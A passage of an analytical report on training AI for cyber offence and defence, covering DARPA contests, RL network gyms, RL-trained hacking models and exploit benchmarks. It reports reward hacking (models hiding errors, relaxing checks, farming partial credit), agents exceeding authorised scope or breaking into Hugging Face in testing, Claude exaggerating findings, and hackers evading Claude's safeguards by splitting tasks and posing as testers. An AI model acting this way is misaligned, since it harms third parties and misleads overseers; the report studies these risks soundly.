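In the data fuzyll published, Mayhem's score is identical to that of the hypothetical machine that did nothing for the 24 rounds from 71 to 94. Mayhem had gained its whole margin over that machine between rounds 7 and 29. It started working again near the end, and it won partly because a machine lost so little by being idle.

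The team never established the cause. Members told Vamosi that Mayhem had been sending answers for rounds that were already over, perhaps because a failing disk had created a growing backlog. They had kept few logs and had never tested a game that long, which may be partly because they had little practice time on the real contest system. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that practice sessions there averaged 30 minutes, enough for about five rounds, so a fault that took hours to appear was unlikely to show up.

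This weakens one supposed advantage of hand-written code, that people can read it to find the cause of a bad decision. Mayhem's developers had all of its code and could still only theorize about what went wrong. Other machines also malfunctioned. One reverted patches that were working perfectly, because an unrelated program was using too much of the processor, and another replaced successful attacks with random guesses.

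In one welcome surprise, Xandra found a flaw that DARPA's programmers didn't know about, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA Computer Scientists Win $1 Million in National Cybersecurity Challenge*. Mayhem failed by doing nothing, which was largely harmless and, under the scoring rules, a fairly good move.

### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

In DARPA's second contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that used large language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Unlike in the first contest, the systems did not face opponents. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code and records of all seven finalists. The August 2025 final ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language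 model use.

Teams earned 3 to 6 points for repairing a flaw, depending on how quickly they did it, and only 1 or 2 for proving that a flaw existed. An input that crashed the program was enough proof, so teams did not have to take control of anything. They could also earn points by judging whether warnings from other tools were real and by linking related findings correctly. A high rate of wrong submissions reduced a team's score, by 6% if half were wrong and by 13% if three-fifths were. Theori, which finished third, had more points than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, before it lost 16.3 points to this penalty.

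The finalists had no rivals to attack, so they had nothing to gain from sabotage. The contest is reassuring about what automated repair can do, but it isn't evidence about how the same technology behaves when systems attack each other. The systems were also less isolated than in 2016. Each ran in a restricted network but could reach the language models and download the components it needed to build software.

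The finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They also found 18 real flaws. CyberScoop put the average time at 45 minutes and reported that the systems repaired 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java code but none of the six in C. At the semifinal a year earlier, the entrants had found 22 planted flaws, repaired 15, and found one real flaw, in the database software SQLite3, according to DARPA (2024).

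Trail of Bits (2025) reports that the top three prizes went to Team Atlanta ($4 million), Trail of Bits itself ($3 million) and Theori ($1.5 million). Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, Trail of Bits 219.4 and Theori 210.7.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of that lead to the winning system continuing to run. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and the last-placed one produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws in the projects they analysed. They estimate that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. fuzyll reached a similar conclusion about a system that did nothing in the 2016 contest.

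These systems combined language models trained elsewhere with workflows designed by people, and the contest's score was not used to train the models. Zhang and colleagues found only one team, the winner, that used models it had tuned itself, and it used them to fetch relevant code. They also tested two simpler repair agents in the laboratory and had people check the patches by hand, which showed that some patches passed every automatic test but were still wrong. If tests like those had supplied the reward in training, the wrong patches would have been rewarded too.

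### From Plan X to Project IKE

By 2016 the Pentagon had been trying to speed up its hacking operations for several years. DARPA announced Plan X in 2012, arguing that cyberspace "operates at machine speed, not human speed". At the time, American military hackers planned operations on whiteboards and carried handwritten slips to a central desk. The Center for Public Integrity, which interviewed people who had worked on Plan X, reported that its developers first experimented with holograms and hand gestures, then turned to software that ran several tools in sequence. Edward Cardon, the general in charge of the Army's cyber forces, told the developers in 2015 that they were thinking too small.

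Cardon, who was in Las Vegas for the contest, told the Center for Public Integrity that he saw at once how the military could run its operations by combining such a machine with Plan X. In December 2018 the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which turns promising research into usable weapons, took over Plan X and renamed it Project IKE. The office told the main contractor, Two Six Labs, to make more predictions with machine learning.

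The contest is an odd basis for that instruction. Mayhem was a scripted system that won partly by doing nothing, and most of the audience didn't know anything had gone wrong. It had shown that a machine could find and repair flaws in small artificial programs, but not that one could learn to plan an operation or predict its outcome. ForAllSecure's own work for the Pentagon stayed closer to what Mayhem had done. The company had a $45 million contract to find bugs in military software, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*.

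IKE was meant to give commanders one number for an operation's chance of success and another for its risk of collateral damage, such as destroying civilian networks connected to the target. Cardon thought this would make approval easier to get, because senior officials had usually said no when he brought them a list of unknowns. If the odds looked good, commanders might eventually let the system proceed by itself, which the Center for Public Integrity described as feasible but not yet in use.

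Putting a number on collateral damage is better than ignoring it, but like a penalty in training, the number can only cover harm that is in the data. Civilian networks connected to the target are easier to account for than organisations that run the same software. Those organisations may have no other connection to the target, like the developers whose work stopped when left-pad disappeared.

It would also be hard to tell whether the number was right. Officials approved only a handful of offensive operations during the Obama years. Suppose a system estimated the risk of harm at 5% per operation, but the true risk was 20%. Five operations in a row would still have about a one in three chance of causing no harm (0.8⁵), so five harmless operations would be weak evidence for the 5% estimate. Ben Buchanan, a professor at Georgetown University, told the Center for Public Integrity that people are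 tempted to trust such figures because they come from a computer.

Cardon's worry was blunter: "The machine is perfectly happy to sacrifice hands to win." The phrase sounds like card-playing, where losing a few hands may be part of winning the game, but the article uses it to support the claim that a computer would let American troops die for a slight advantage. Cardon was not reporting something IKE had done. Still, his remark fairly describes a system that maximises a score if the score doesn't count the hands or troops lost.

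DARPA's other programme, Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), was closer to letting software act alone. It aimed to build systems that could hunt down certain attackers on their own, mainly botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Most of those computers belong to people who don't know about the hijacking, so a system that goes after a botnet on the infected machines is working on bystanders' property, and a mistake can affect them even if it doesn't spread. Jeff Karrels, who ran the division at Two Six Labs that worked on both programmes, thought the technology was nearly ready and that the big question was whether US Cyber Command would unleash it.

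## Reinforcement learning agents in simulated networks, 2018 to 2025

Around the time Plan X became Project IKE, researchers began using rewards to train agents to attack or defend a network. The agents practised on simulated networks called gyms. Whoever builds a gym decides what the agent can observe, what it can do and what earns points, and those decisions limit what researchers can learn from an experiment about destructive behaviour.

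CyberBattleSim, a simple example that Microsoft released in April 2021, represents a company's network as a set of connected machines, each with a value, properties such as its operating system, and planted weaknesses. No real attack code runs, and each weakness is only a rule that specifies when it applies, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and what the attacker gains, such as a password or control of a machine.

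The attacker starts with one machine and can't see most of the network. It can attack the machine it is on, attack another remotely, or connect to another. When it captures a machine, it receives that machine's value as a reward, so it gets more for a database server than for a test machine. The highest-scoring policy therefore captures everything valuable it can reach. Because the designers chose a reward that favours indiscriminate attacks, we can't infer from this policy whether training would favour them without such a reward.

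### Attackers that learned

In one of Microsoft's small simulated networks, an agent choosing actions at random took about 500 steps to capture the machines. A person playing for the first time needed about 50, and the best possible sequence took about 20. In a separate benchmark, some learning algorithms gradually reached human level, while others still performed poorly after 50 rounds. Only the attacker learned; the defender had fixed probabilities of noticing an intrusion and wiping the infected machine. Microsoft acknowledged that an attacker as erratic as the random agent should quickly set off alarms on a real network.

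Canada's defence research agency built a more realistic training environment, CyGIL. *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes how it pairs a network of virtual machines, where the agent uses real attack tools, with a fast simulator built from recordings of what happened there. The agent practises briefly on the virtual machines, trains in the simulator until it stops improving, and is then tested on the virtual machines. If it does badly, it collects more recordings and the cycle repeats. This cut training time from more than 96 hours to about 15.

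The attacker learned here too, and Li and colleagues describe no active defender in the experiment. The reward for each action was

$$r=w-c$$

where c, the cost of acting, was always 1, and w was 100 when the agent captured the domain controller, the server that manages everyone's accounts. A round ended at that point or after 80 actions. The best possible total was 92, which corresponds to eight actions that all work the first time.

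Li and colleagues then changed the network in four ways, such as renaming machines or moving them to other parts of the network, and ran the trained agent ten times on each version. It reached the domain controller in all 40 runs, so it had evidently learned more than a map of one network. But the altered versions kept every weakness the agent relied on and the connections between the machines that mattered, so the test did not show that it could find a new way in.

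### Defenders and their scripted opponents

Most of the public work on defence used the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions run by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of five allied countries. The second, CAGE 2, was open from 1 April to 11 July 2022, according to DST Group, Australia's defence research agency. The CAGE 2 network had 13 machines in three zones, and the attacker had to pass through staff computers and company servers to reach a critical operational server.

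The defender observed four bits of information about each machine, 52 bits in all. Each turn it could watch the network, examine a machine, remove malicious software, restore a machine to a known good state, set up a decoy service, or do nothing. The simulation also included ordinary users, whose activity caused false alarms (Wolk and colleagues, 2022, *Beyond CAGE*).

The attackers in CAGE 2 followed strategies that the organisers had written, and did not learn. One attacker, B-line, took the shortest route to the critical server, while another, Meander, tried to capture the whole network on the way.

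*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from the research institute SRI, analysed two trained defenders from the competition. The defenders generally cleared an intrusion within one or two steps. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly. But some important actions had no effect between 40% and 99% of the time, and the defenders sometimes took a penalty for restoring a machine when they could have removed the intruder without one.

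The competition's winner was tiny by the standards of machine learning. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winner's neural networks had 20,938 adjustable parameters, compared with 159 million in an agent that plays the video game Dota 2. The winner considered only 36 of the 158 available actions.

A defender that beats a scripted opponent may only have memorised the script. One remedy is to let the attacker learn as well. *Competitive RL for ACO*, a Canadian military college thesis, does this on the CAGE network using fictitious play. Each side trains against a sample of its opponent's strategies from different stages of training, so that it doesn't prepare only for the latest one.

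In a related test, Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2024), which funded research on behalf of Britain's defence laboratory, trained an attacker specifically to find weaknesses in a CAGE 2 defender and measured how much more the attacker scored than with its existing tactics. The gain fell from 39.52 points at the start of the process to −12.50 at the end, meaning the attacker could no longer find better tactics. This is a stronger result than beating B-line, though a failed search doesn't prove that no winning attack exists.

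| Environment | Attacker | Defender | What the reward counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberBattleSim (2021) | Learned | Fixed probabilities | Value of captured machines |
| CAGE 2 (2022) | Scripted | Learned, in the entries discussed here | Captured machines, disruption of the critical server, restores |
| CyGIL (2023) | Learned | None described | Capture of one server, minus 1 per action |
| Frazer-Nash's test on CAGE 2 (2024) | Learned | Learned | How much a better attack could gain |
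| CAGE 4 (2024) | Scripted, with randomly chosen strategies | Learned, in teams of five | Users unable to work, and harm by the attacker |

### What a defender paid for taking machines offline

Lohn and colleagues point out that an agent told to keep malware off all systems could succeed by turning every system off. Designers usually try to prevent this by penalizing disruptive actions, much as machines in the 2016 contest lost points when their services went down.

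Yawning Titan, a British training environment, deducts 1 point from a defending agent's score for restoring a machine, 10 for isolating one from the network and none for reconnecting it. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) described such values as arbitrary in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* and found no clear justification for them. CAGE 2 similarly deducted a fixed number of points when a defender restored a machine, regardless of how many people depended on it.

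Bates and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. In Yawning Titan, they trained defenders with several rewards against a scripted attacker whose attempts always succeeded unless a decoy stopped them. The defender could scan the network, place a decoy or restore a machine by wiping it back to a clean state. The table gives the average number of restores per 100-step round.

| Reward | Charge per restore | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first | Order varies |
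|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for each step that ends with no machine captured | 0 | 100 | 0.6 | 59 |
| −1 per captured machine | 0 | 88 | 60 | 89 |
| −1 per captured machine, plus charges for actions | 0.5 | 81 | 41 | 81 |

With the simplest reward, the defending agent restored a machine at every step when the attacker moved first, and nothing in its score discouraged this. When the defender moved first, it restored almost no machines under the same reward, because it could place decoys before the attack arrived. In that setting, 23 of 25 training runs on the largest network, which had 50 machines, found a policy that never lost a machine.

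This is the closest these experiments come to testing selection directly. Training settled on the most disruptive available action when it worked best and largely abandoned it when a gentler one worked better, although the action carried no penalty in either case. Whether training selects an unpenalized harmful action therefore depends on the alternatives, as in the invented example of the shared component.

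The half-point penalty for restoring a machine had a modest effect. The defending agent lost 1 point for every step a machine stayed captured, so a restore was worthwhile if it kept the machine clean for a single step. A larger penalty might have had more effect, but it might also have taught the agent to tolerate intruders.

Penalizing an action can lead agents to take it more often. In a corrected version of CAGE 2, agents trained with the competition's standard reward, which penalizes restores, made about 86 restores per round. Other agents were trained with a simpler reward, which gave a point whenever the attacker held no machine beyond the staff computers and had no penalty for restores. They made about 66. Agents trained with the standard reward restored company servers 57 times per round, compared with 3 times for those trained with the simpler reward, probably because the simpler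 reward gave agents more to gain from stopping the attacker before it reached the servers.

The standard reward did protect the critical server better than the simpler reward, with the attacker disrupting it 0.03 times per round on average rather than 0.28. The worst result, 4.93 disruptions per round, came from a reward that penalised only that disruption. Bates and colleagues explain that an agent learns less and less from such a penalty as it improves, because the bad outcome becomes rarer. This makes it hard to prevent rare collateral damage with a penalty. Even if the simulator registers the damage perfectly, the agent may not encounter it often enough to learn to avoid it.

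CAGE 4, which opened in February 2024, based the penalty for disruption on who was using a machine and when, instead of applying a flat penalty. In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, every machine has a simulated user, and the defenders lose points when a user can't work or can't reach a service. Restoring a machine makes it unavailable for five steps. If its user tried to work in all five, the defenders would lose 5 points in an operational zone at ordinary times and 50 while that zone was running a mission.

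Those users belong to the organisations taking part in the mission. The network also has a zone called the Internet, where the penalty for every kind of failure is zero. During missions, the penalties also drop to zero for the contractor that controls the drones. A reward like this can train a defender to avoid harming its own side's users, but not to avoid harming people outside.

Another kind of reward is based on whether the mission succeeded. In a British project on military convoys, the defenders earned 5 points for each vehicle that arrived with its cargo on time, 4 if it arrived with its cargo late, 2 if it arrived without its cargo and nothing if it never arrived. An agent can't earn those points by shutting down every vehicle, but it could still earn them at the expense of other road users, who are not included in the score.

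### Reward hacking and hidden failures

The literature on these gyms contains more warnings about reward hacking than clear examples of it. Turning off every system is a hypothetical case. *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) uses another hypothetical case, a network defender that locks every account, to illustrate a badly chosen reward. TTCP reserved the right to disqualify entrants who gained an unfair advantage by exploiting any mechanism of the competition, but the rule doesn't show that anyone did.

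In the British programme, a learning attacker got stuck repeating the same action. The researchers thought the agent had settled too early on a poor strategy, and they fixed the problem by gradually reducing how much each round of training changed the policy. Repetition counts as reward hacking only if the repeated action earns points, and they reported no sign that it did.

Bates and colleagues found that a perfect score could hide successful attacks. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained with the simplest reward earned the full 100 points per round, although the attacker captured a machine in about nine steps out of ten. The simulator checked for captured machines only at the end of each step, after the defender had wiped them. This was not cheating, because no policy could have done better under that turn order. But a designer who looked only at the reward would conclude that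 the attacker had never got in. On a live network, an intruder could steal a file or disable a service before the defender wiped the machine.

In CAGE 2, the penalty for a captured machine was meant to apply to any successful exploit, but only certain kinds reliably triggered it. Agents trained on the original version therefore learned from rewards that did not reliably penalize the other kinds.

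### How far the results carry

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to security. They looked for eleven methodological pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper, with at least two in every paper. Two reviewers judged each paper separately and agreed 81.5% of the time before resolving their disagreements.

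The average includes pitfalls that were only partly present in a paper. It falls to about three, by the review's figures, if only those marked as fully present are counted. That is still a lot, since a single pitfall can undermine a result. The most common pitfall, present at least partly in 71% of papers, was failing to show that training had reached a stable policy. In 67%, the researchers had not properly examined how much results varied between training runs, and 41% used environments that were too simple to some degree.

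Only seven of the papers concern autonomous network defence and six concern penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses. The rest cover subjects such as malware detection, so the average describes the wider field better than it describes these gyms. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis also co-wrote the review, so it and the reward study are not independent criticisms.

The review's own experiments are more directly relevant to CAGE. A score of zero is perfect, and lower scores are worse. A defender trained against the B-line attacker scored −19 against it and −104 against the Meander attacker. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17 in that order and −73 when the attacker moved first. Training against both attackers helped somewhat, but the resulting defender still scored −79 against Meander, worse than a defender trained against Meander alone.

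These were changes between opponents that the organisers had written, within one small simulator. A live network also gains and loses machines. Lohn and colleagues pointed out that it wasn't clear how to give an agent another device to defend, because the shape of its neural network is fixed before training begins. Drawing partly on 23 expert interviews, they concluded in June 2023 that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally, that capabilities were "rudimentary and incomplete", and that success was years away and not guaranteed. Georgetown also published this joint report, and the one-page version, CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, is more hopeful and describes the barriers as "surmountable".

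By 2024 a British programme had evidence that some defensive agents trained by reinforcement learning were effective. In a simple simulated scenario, a trained defender outscored a rules-based one in about half of cases. The rules had been written with an expert who had more than ten years' experience. On a simulated ship's control system, teams of trained defenders found winning strategies more than 95% of the time while seeing only 75% of alerts. But the largest network that the programme's main projects had successfully defended had about twenty machines, and most projects had trained their agents on five network layouts or fewer.

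The programme also tested an agent on physical equipment, including sensors, a robot, servers and laptops, by launching a real attack. The agent blocked the connections between the attacking machines and their targets and left the rest of the network running. The researchers considered this comparable to what a human defender would do. This was only one trial, but it shows that a trained agent does not always choose the most disruptive response.

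### Whether a destructive attack could have won

In CyberBattleSim, an attacker could capture machines but not break them. CyGIL's attacker had sixteen techniques for exploring the network, obtaining credentials and moving between machines, but none for disabling software. Neither agent could therefore have learned to win by destroying something, even if that would have worked well. Attackers in CAGE could stop a service, but stopping the critical server was their assigned goal, so their doing so is not evidence about side effects either way.

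CyGIL offers one suggestive case. When its agent chose an action, the attack tool by default ran it from every machine the agent controlled, against every suitable destination. Li and colleagues call this a "smashing" attack, meant to spread and do as much as possible before somebody stops it. They adopted it partly because choosing one exact source and target made training far longer and often failed to produce the best strategy in the time available, though they give no measured comparison. The agent would have gained no extra reward for precision anyway, because it lost 1 point per action whether the action touched one machine or twenty.

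People chose the indiscriminate method; it did not emerge from training. But it was easier to train and handled changes to the network better, so a designer with a deadline could choose it again. Li and colleagues were still working on a version that could pick a single target quietly.

The gyms were also limited in the harm they could record. CAGE 4 includes services shared within one organisation, but none of the gyms included a component that unrelated organisations depended on. They did not model lasting damage, since a restore returned a machine to a good state and everything else reset at the end of the round. They also did not simulate a supervisor trying to keep up with the agent, so the experiments could not measure how much damage it might do before a person intervened.

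Testing the concern properly would require a simulator that includes outside organisations, a component they share with the target, and losses that remain after systems are restored. The agent would need to be able to either disable that component or attack the target alone. Researchers could then vary how well each method works and how much of the outside harm they count in the reward, and see which method the agent learns to use.

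## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to hack, 2024 to 2026

The agents in the simulated networks began training with no knowledge of computers and chose their actions from a short list. A large language model has learned from code, manuals and accounts of past break-ins before anyone trains it to hack. It can also type any command into a terminal.

This head start reduces the practice an agent needs. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on puzzles that hid a secret string behind weak encryption. Training took about 8,000 attempts (250 steps of 32) on one graphics processor. Even at the start, about 95% of the model's requests to run code were in the right format. The share of attempts that found the string rose from 10% to 30%.

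The trained model found the string in at least one of eight tries on 88% of new puzzles. Muzsai and colleagues give the figure before training as 35% in their text but 10% in their tables. The trained model was unreliable, solving only 24% of the puzzles in most of its eight tries. On a broader set of 120 hacking challenges, it did barely better than before training, though versions given hints during training reached 18%.

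### A win that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, which is expensive for many jobs because a person has to judge the result. Hacking is easier to score. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that a successful intruder usually has clear proof, such as access to something forbidden. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a program compares the string the agent submits with the correct one. The reward is usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so thousands of attempts can run without human review.

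Several of these projects train with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the method compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the average for the group:

$$A_i=R_i-\bar{R}$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.)

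Suppose two of eight attempts capture the flag. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. Both successful attempts get +0.75 even if one read a single file and the other crashed a server to get in. A careful attempt that narrowly failed gets −0.25, like all the other failures.

If all eight attempts fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Designers therefore often add partial credit, which causes other problems.

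### What the reward leaves out

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a model for matching the commands in more than 500 expert walkthroughs, then let it practise in a live capture-the-flag environment. In the second stage, the model earned 1 point for the flag and 0.1 for each command that ran successfully. It lost 0.1 for each command that failed, and 0.2 if it finished by submitting a wrong flag. The trained model solved 24.2% of the tasks in one benchmark and 15.0% in another.

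That formula does not account for scope, stealth or damage. The agent earns 0.1 for a command whether it deletes a file or lists it, and it earns as much from ten commands that run without achieving anything as from capturing the flag.

The model trained by Muzsai and colleagues could earn a reward of 0.8 for well-formatted answers and working code without solving the puzzle, and another 1 for a correct answer. When they trained it on harder puzzles, it tended to collect the partial credit and stop trying to solve them, which is a mild case of reward hacking. They trained it on easy puzzles instead.

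An agent in the same study crashed the container its code ran in by trying to list every six-character string. There are about 735 billion such strings using printable characters alone. The reward did not penalise using up memory, but the crash doesn't show that training favoured the method, because small models that had not been through the training also crashed their environments with brute-force searches.

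Ordinary programming provides better evidence of selection. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that was trained by reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks, 68% coding and 4% cybersecurity. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so roughly 1,000 were attempts at hacking tasks.

The developers also trained one version on coding alone, with and without a second model that graded the solutions. When trained with only pass-or-fail tests, the model increasingly relaxed validation checks, hid errors and changed settings to suit the evaluation. These changes made it more likely to pass but could go beyond the task. The grader ranked passing solutions partly by how little they changed and whether they had effects outside the task. Models trained with the grader tended to write smaller patches that stayed within scope.

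This is the selection claim in a milder setting, with a partial remedy. The remedy is only partial because a destructive win still scores far above a failure. In the group of eight above, suppose the grader gives the careful win a quality factor of 1 and the destructive win 0.5. The method scales down the destructive win, then multiplies both wins by the same factor so that they still total 1.5. The careful win ends with +1.0, the destructive win with +0.5, and each failure with −0.25.

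If the destructive win is the only win in its group, the rescaling cancels the whole penalty. In practice the developers cap the rescaling, which would leave some of the penalty in place. This kind of grading is therefore least effective in the cases where it is most important, those where careful methods rarely succeed.

A knowledgeable model may also be slow to find the careful method. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models on small grid puzzles. In some puzzles, the agent received one score while a hidden score measured safety. Training raised the first score but widened the gap between the two. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, which led them to find a rewarding strategy early and settle on it before they came across the safe one. Prompting the models to explore more did not solve this. The puzzles were far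 simpler than a computer network and the trained models were small, so the result only suggests that hacking agents might behave the same way.

### Training, copying and prompting

A model can learn to hack well by imitating other models instead of by trial and error. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, built an environment with 658 capture-the-flag challenges and recorded two existing models solving 274 of them. They then trained other models to imitate 486 of the recordings. The training raised success rates by up to 11.6 percentage points, and the best model solved 31.9% of the test challenges on the first try.

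The recordings used for training were still selected for success, so the models could have learned to copy a successful attempt that caused damage. But a reviewer could have read all 486 recordings before training, which is hardly possible with the hundreds of thousands of attempts in a large reinforcement learning run.

Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve an open model with eight hours of computing on one high-end AI chip and no outside help. They let the agent make more attempts, gave it more turns per attempt, and had it rewrite its prompts and workflow. They also trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, the only method of the group that changes the model itself. Performance rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point on a test set of 36 tasks from a contest for high-school students. A safety test of a model as released can therefore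 miss much of what an attacker with modest resources could make it do.

Repeated attempts help because the chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, eight attempts have a 57% chance of at least one success. The same formula applies to accidents. If each attempt has a 2% chance of breaking something outside the target, eight attempts have a 15% chance of causing at least one such accident. An exercise can be reset between attempts, which undoes the breakage, but a live network can't. Wei and colleagues note that failed attempts on a live network may lock accounts or trigger blocks, so they assume that an attacker gets only one try.

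The strongest results come from general models that researchers only prompted to hack. Çağatan and Zhao point out that the reward's contribution to these results cannot be isolated, because the training of such models is proprietary and typically includes reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. The benchmarks below therefore measure what the models can do, but give little evidence of why they do it one way rather than another.

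### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent received the vulnerable software and an input that triggered the flaw. It had two hours to use the flaw to break in and retrieve a secret string. With the developers' safety filters off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. The next best model succeeded on 54.

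Retrieving the string counted as a success only if the agent had used the flaw it was assigned, which a second model checked by reading the record of each retrieval. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 strings, 69 of them by other means, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, 90 of them by other means. Usually the agent had come across a more powerful flaw nearby and switched to it. Less often, it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for a new one.

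That is impressive in a benchmark, but if the string alone were the training reward, each of those wins would earn full marks, and the agent would have no reason to keep to the component its operator had authorised. For 58 wins that people had also labelled, one judge model agreed with every human label and another agreed with 56. A computer can apparently check both success and this narrow kind of scope, so a designer could include scope in the reward.

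Turning on standard defences cut Mythos Preview's successes from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. OpenAI's ordinary safety filters stopped GPT-5.5 from making any progress towards a break-in. ExploitGym became better known in July 2026, after an agent taking the test broke into Hugging Face.

A related benchmark, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), measures how far an agent gets in exploiting each flaw, using fixed checks instead of a judge model. Like ExploitGym, it dates from May 2026. OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

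### How fast the capability is growing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length indicates how difficult the tasks are, and the model may take more or less time to complete them. The figure was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

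If that length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that AISI estimated d at 8 months in November 2025 and had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. The length would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year under the first estimate and 5.9 under the second.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. But within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because few people had timed themselves on those six tasks and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its day. AISI could not tell whether the faster progress was a new trend or a single jump. It had also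 capped the amount of text each model could process, because without the cap the models succeeded too often to measure.

AISI also has models attack whole simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. On a small, undefended range, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the full 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

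*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

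The missing security team matters because stealth has not improved as fast as the ability to break in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, while the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. A reward that ignored stealth could produce this pattern, but so could many other things, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the model was rewarded.

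Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability, which it defines partly by the ability to attack hardened systems without human help. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. Much of the disagreement may be about which systems count as hardened.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading companies' models on hacking tasks, a figure it repeats in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further with their own reward.

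### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers broke into a few of them. To get past Claude's safeguards, they split the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be a security firm doing authorised tests.

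Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack to decide when to move from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. They were in the loop for these few large decisions but hardly involved in the rest.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, describes the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI". That is true only if every piece of work counts equally. By that measure, if a model sends 5,000 requests and a person makes five decisions, the person does 0.1% of the work, even though the attack would have stopped without them.

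Other people doubted Anthropic's account of the attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of it, so defenders could not look for it in their own systems or check the story. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, found it hard to believe that attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic was also describing the abilities of its own product, though it reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. The 2026 test results make the claimed ability easier to believe, but they can't confirm what happened in 2025.

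In the campaign, the hackers misused a general model, and nothing suggests that they trained it. The campaign is evidence about how people supervise an agent, and perhaps about an agent's speed, but not about what behavior training selects for.

### Whether people can keep up

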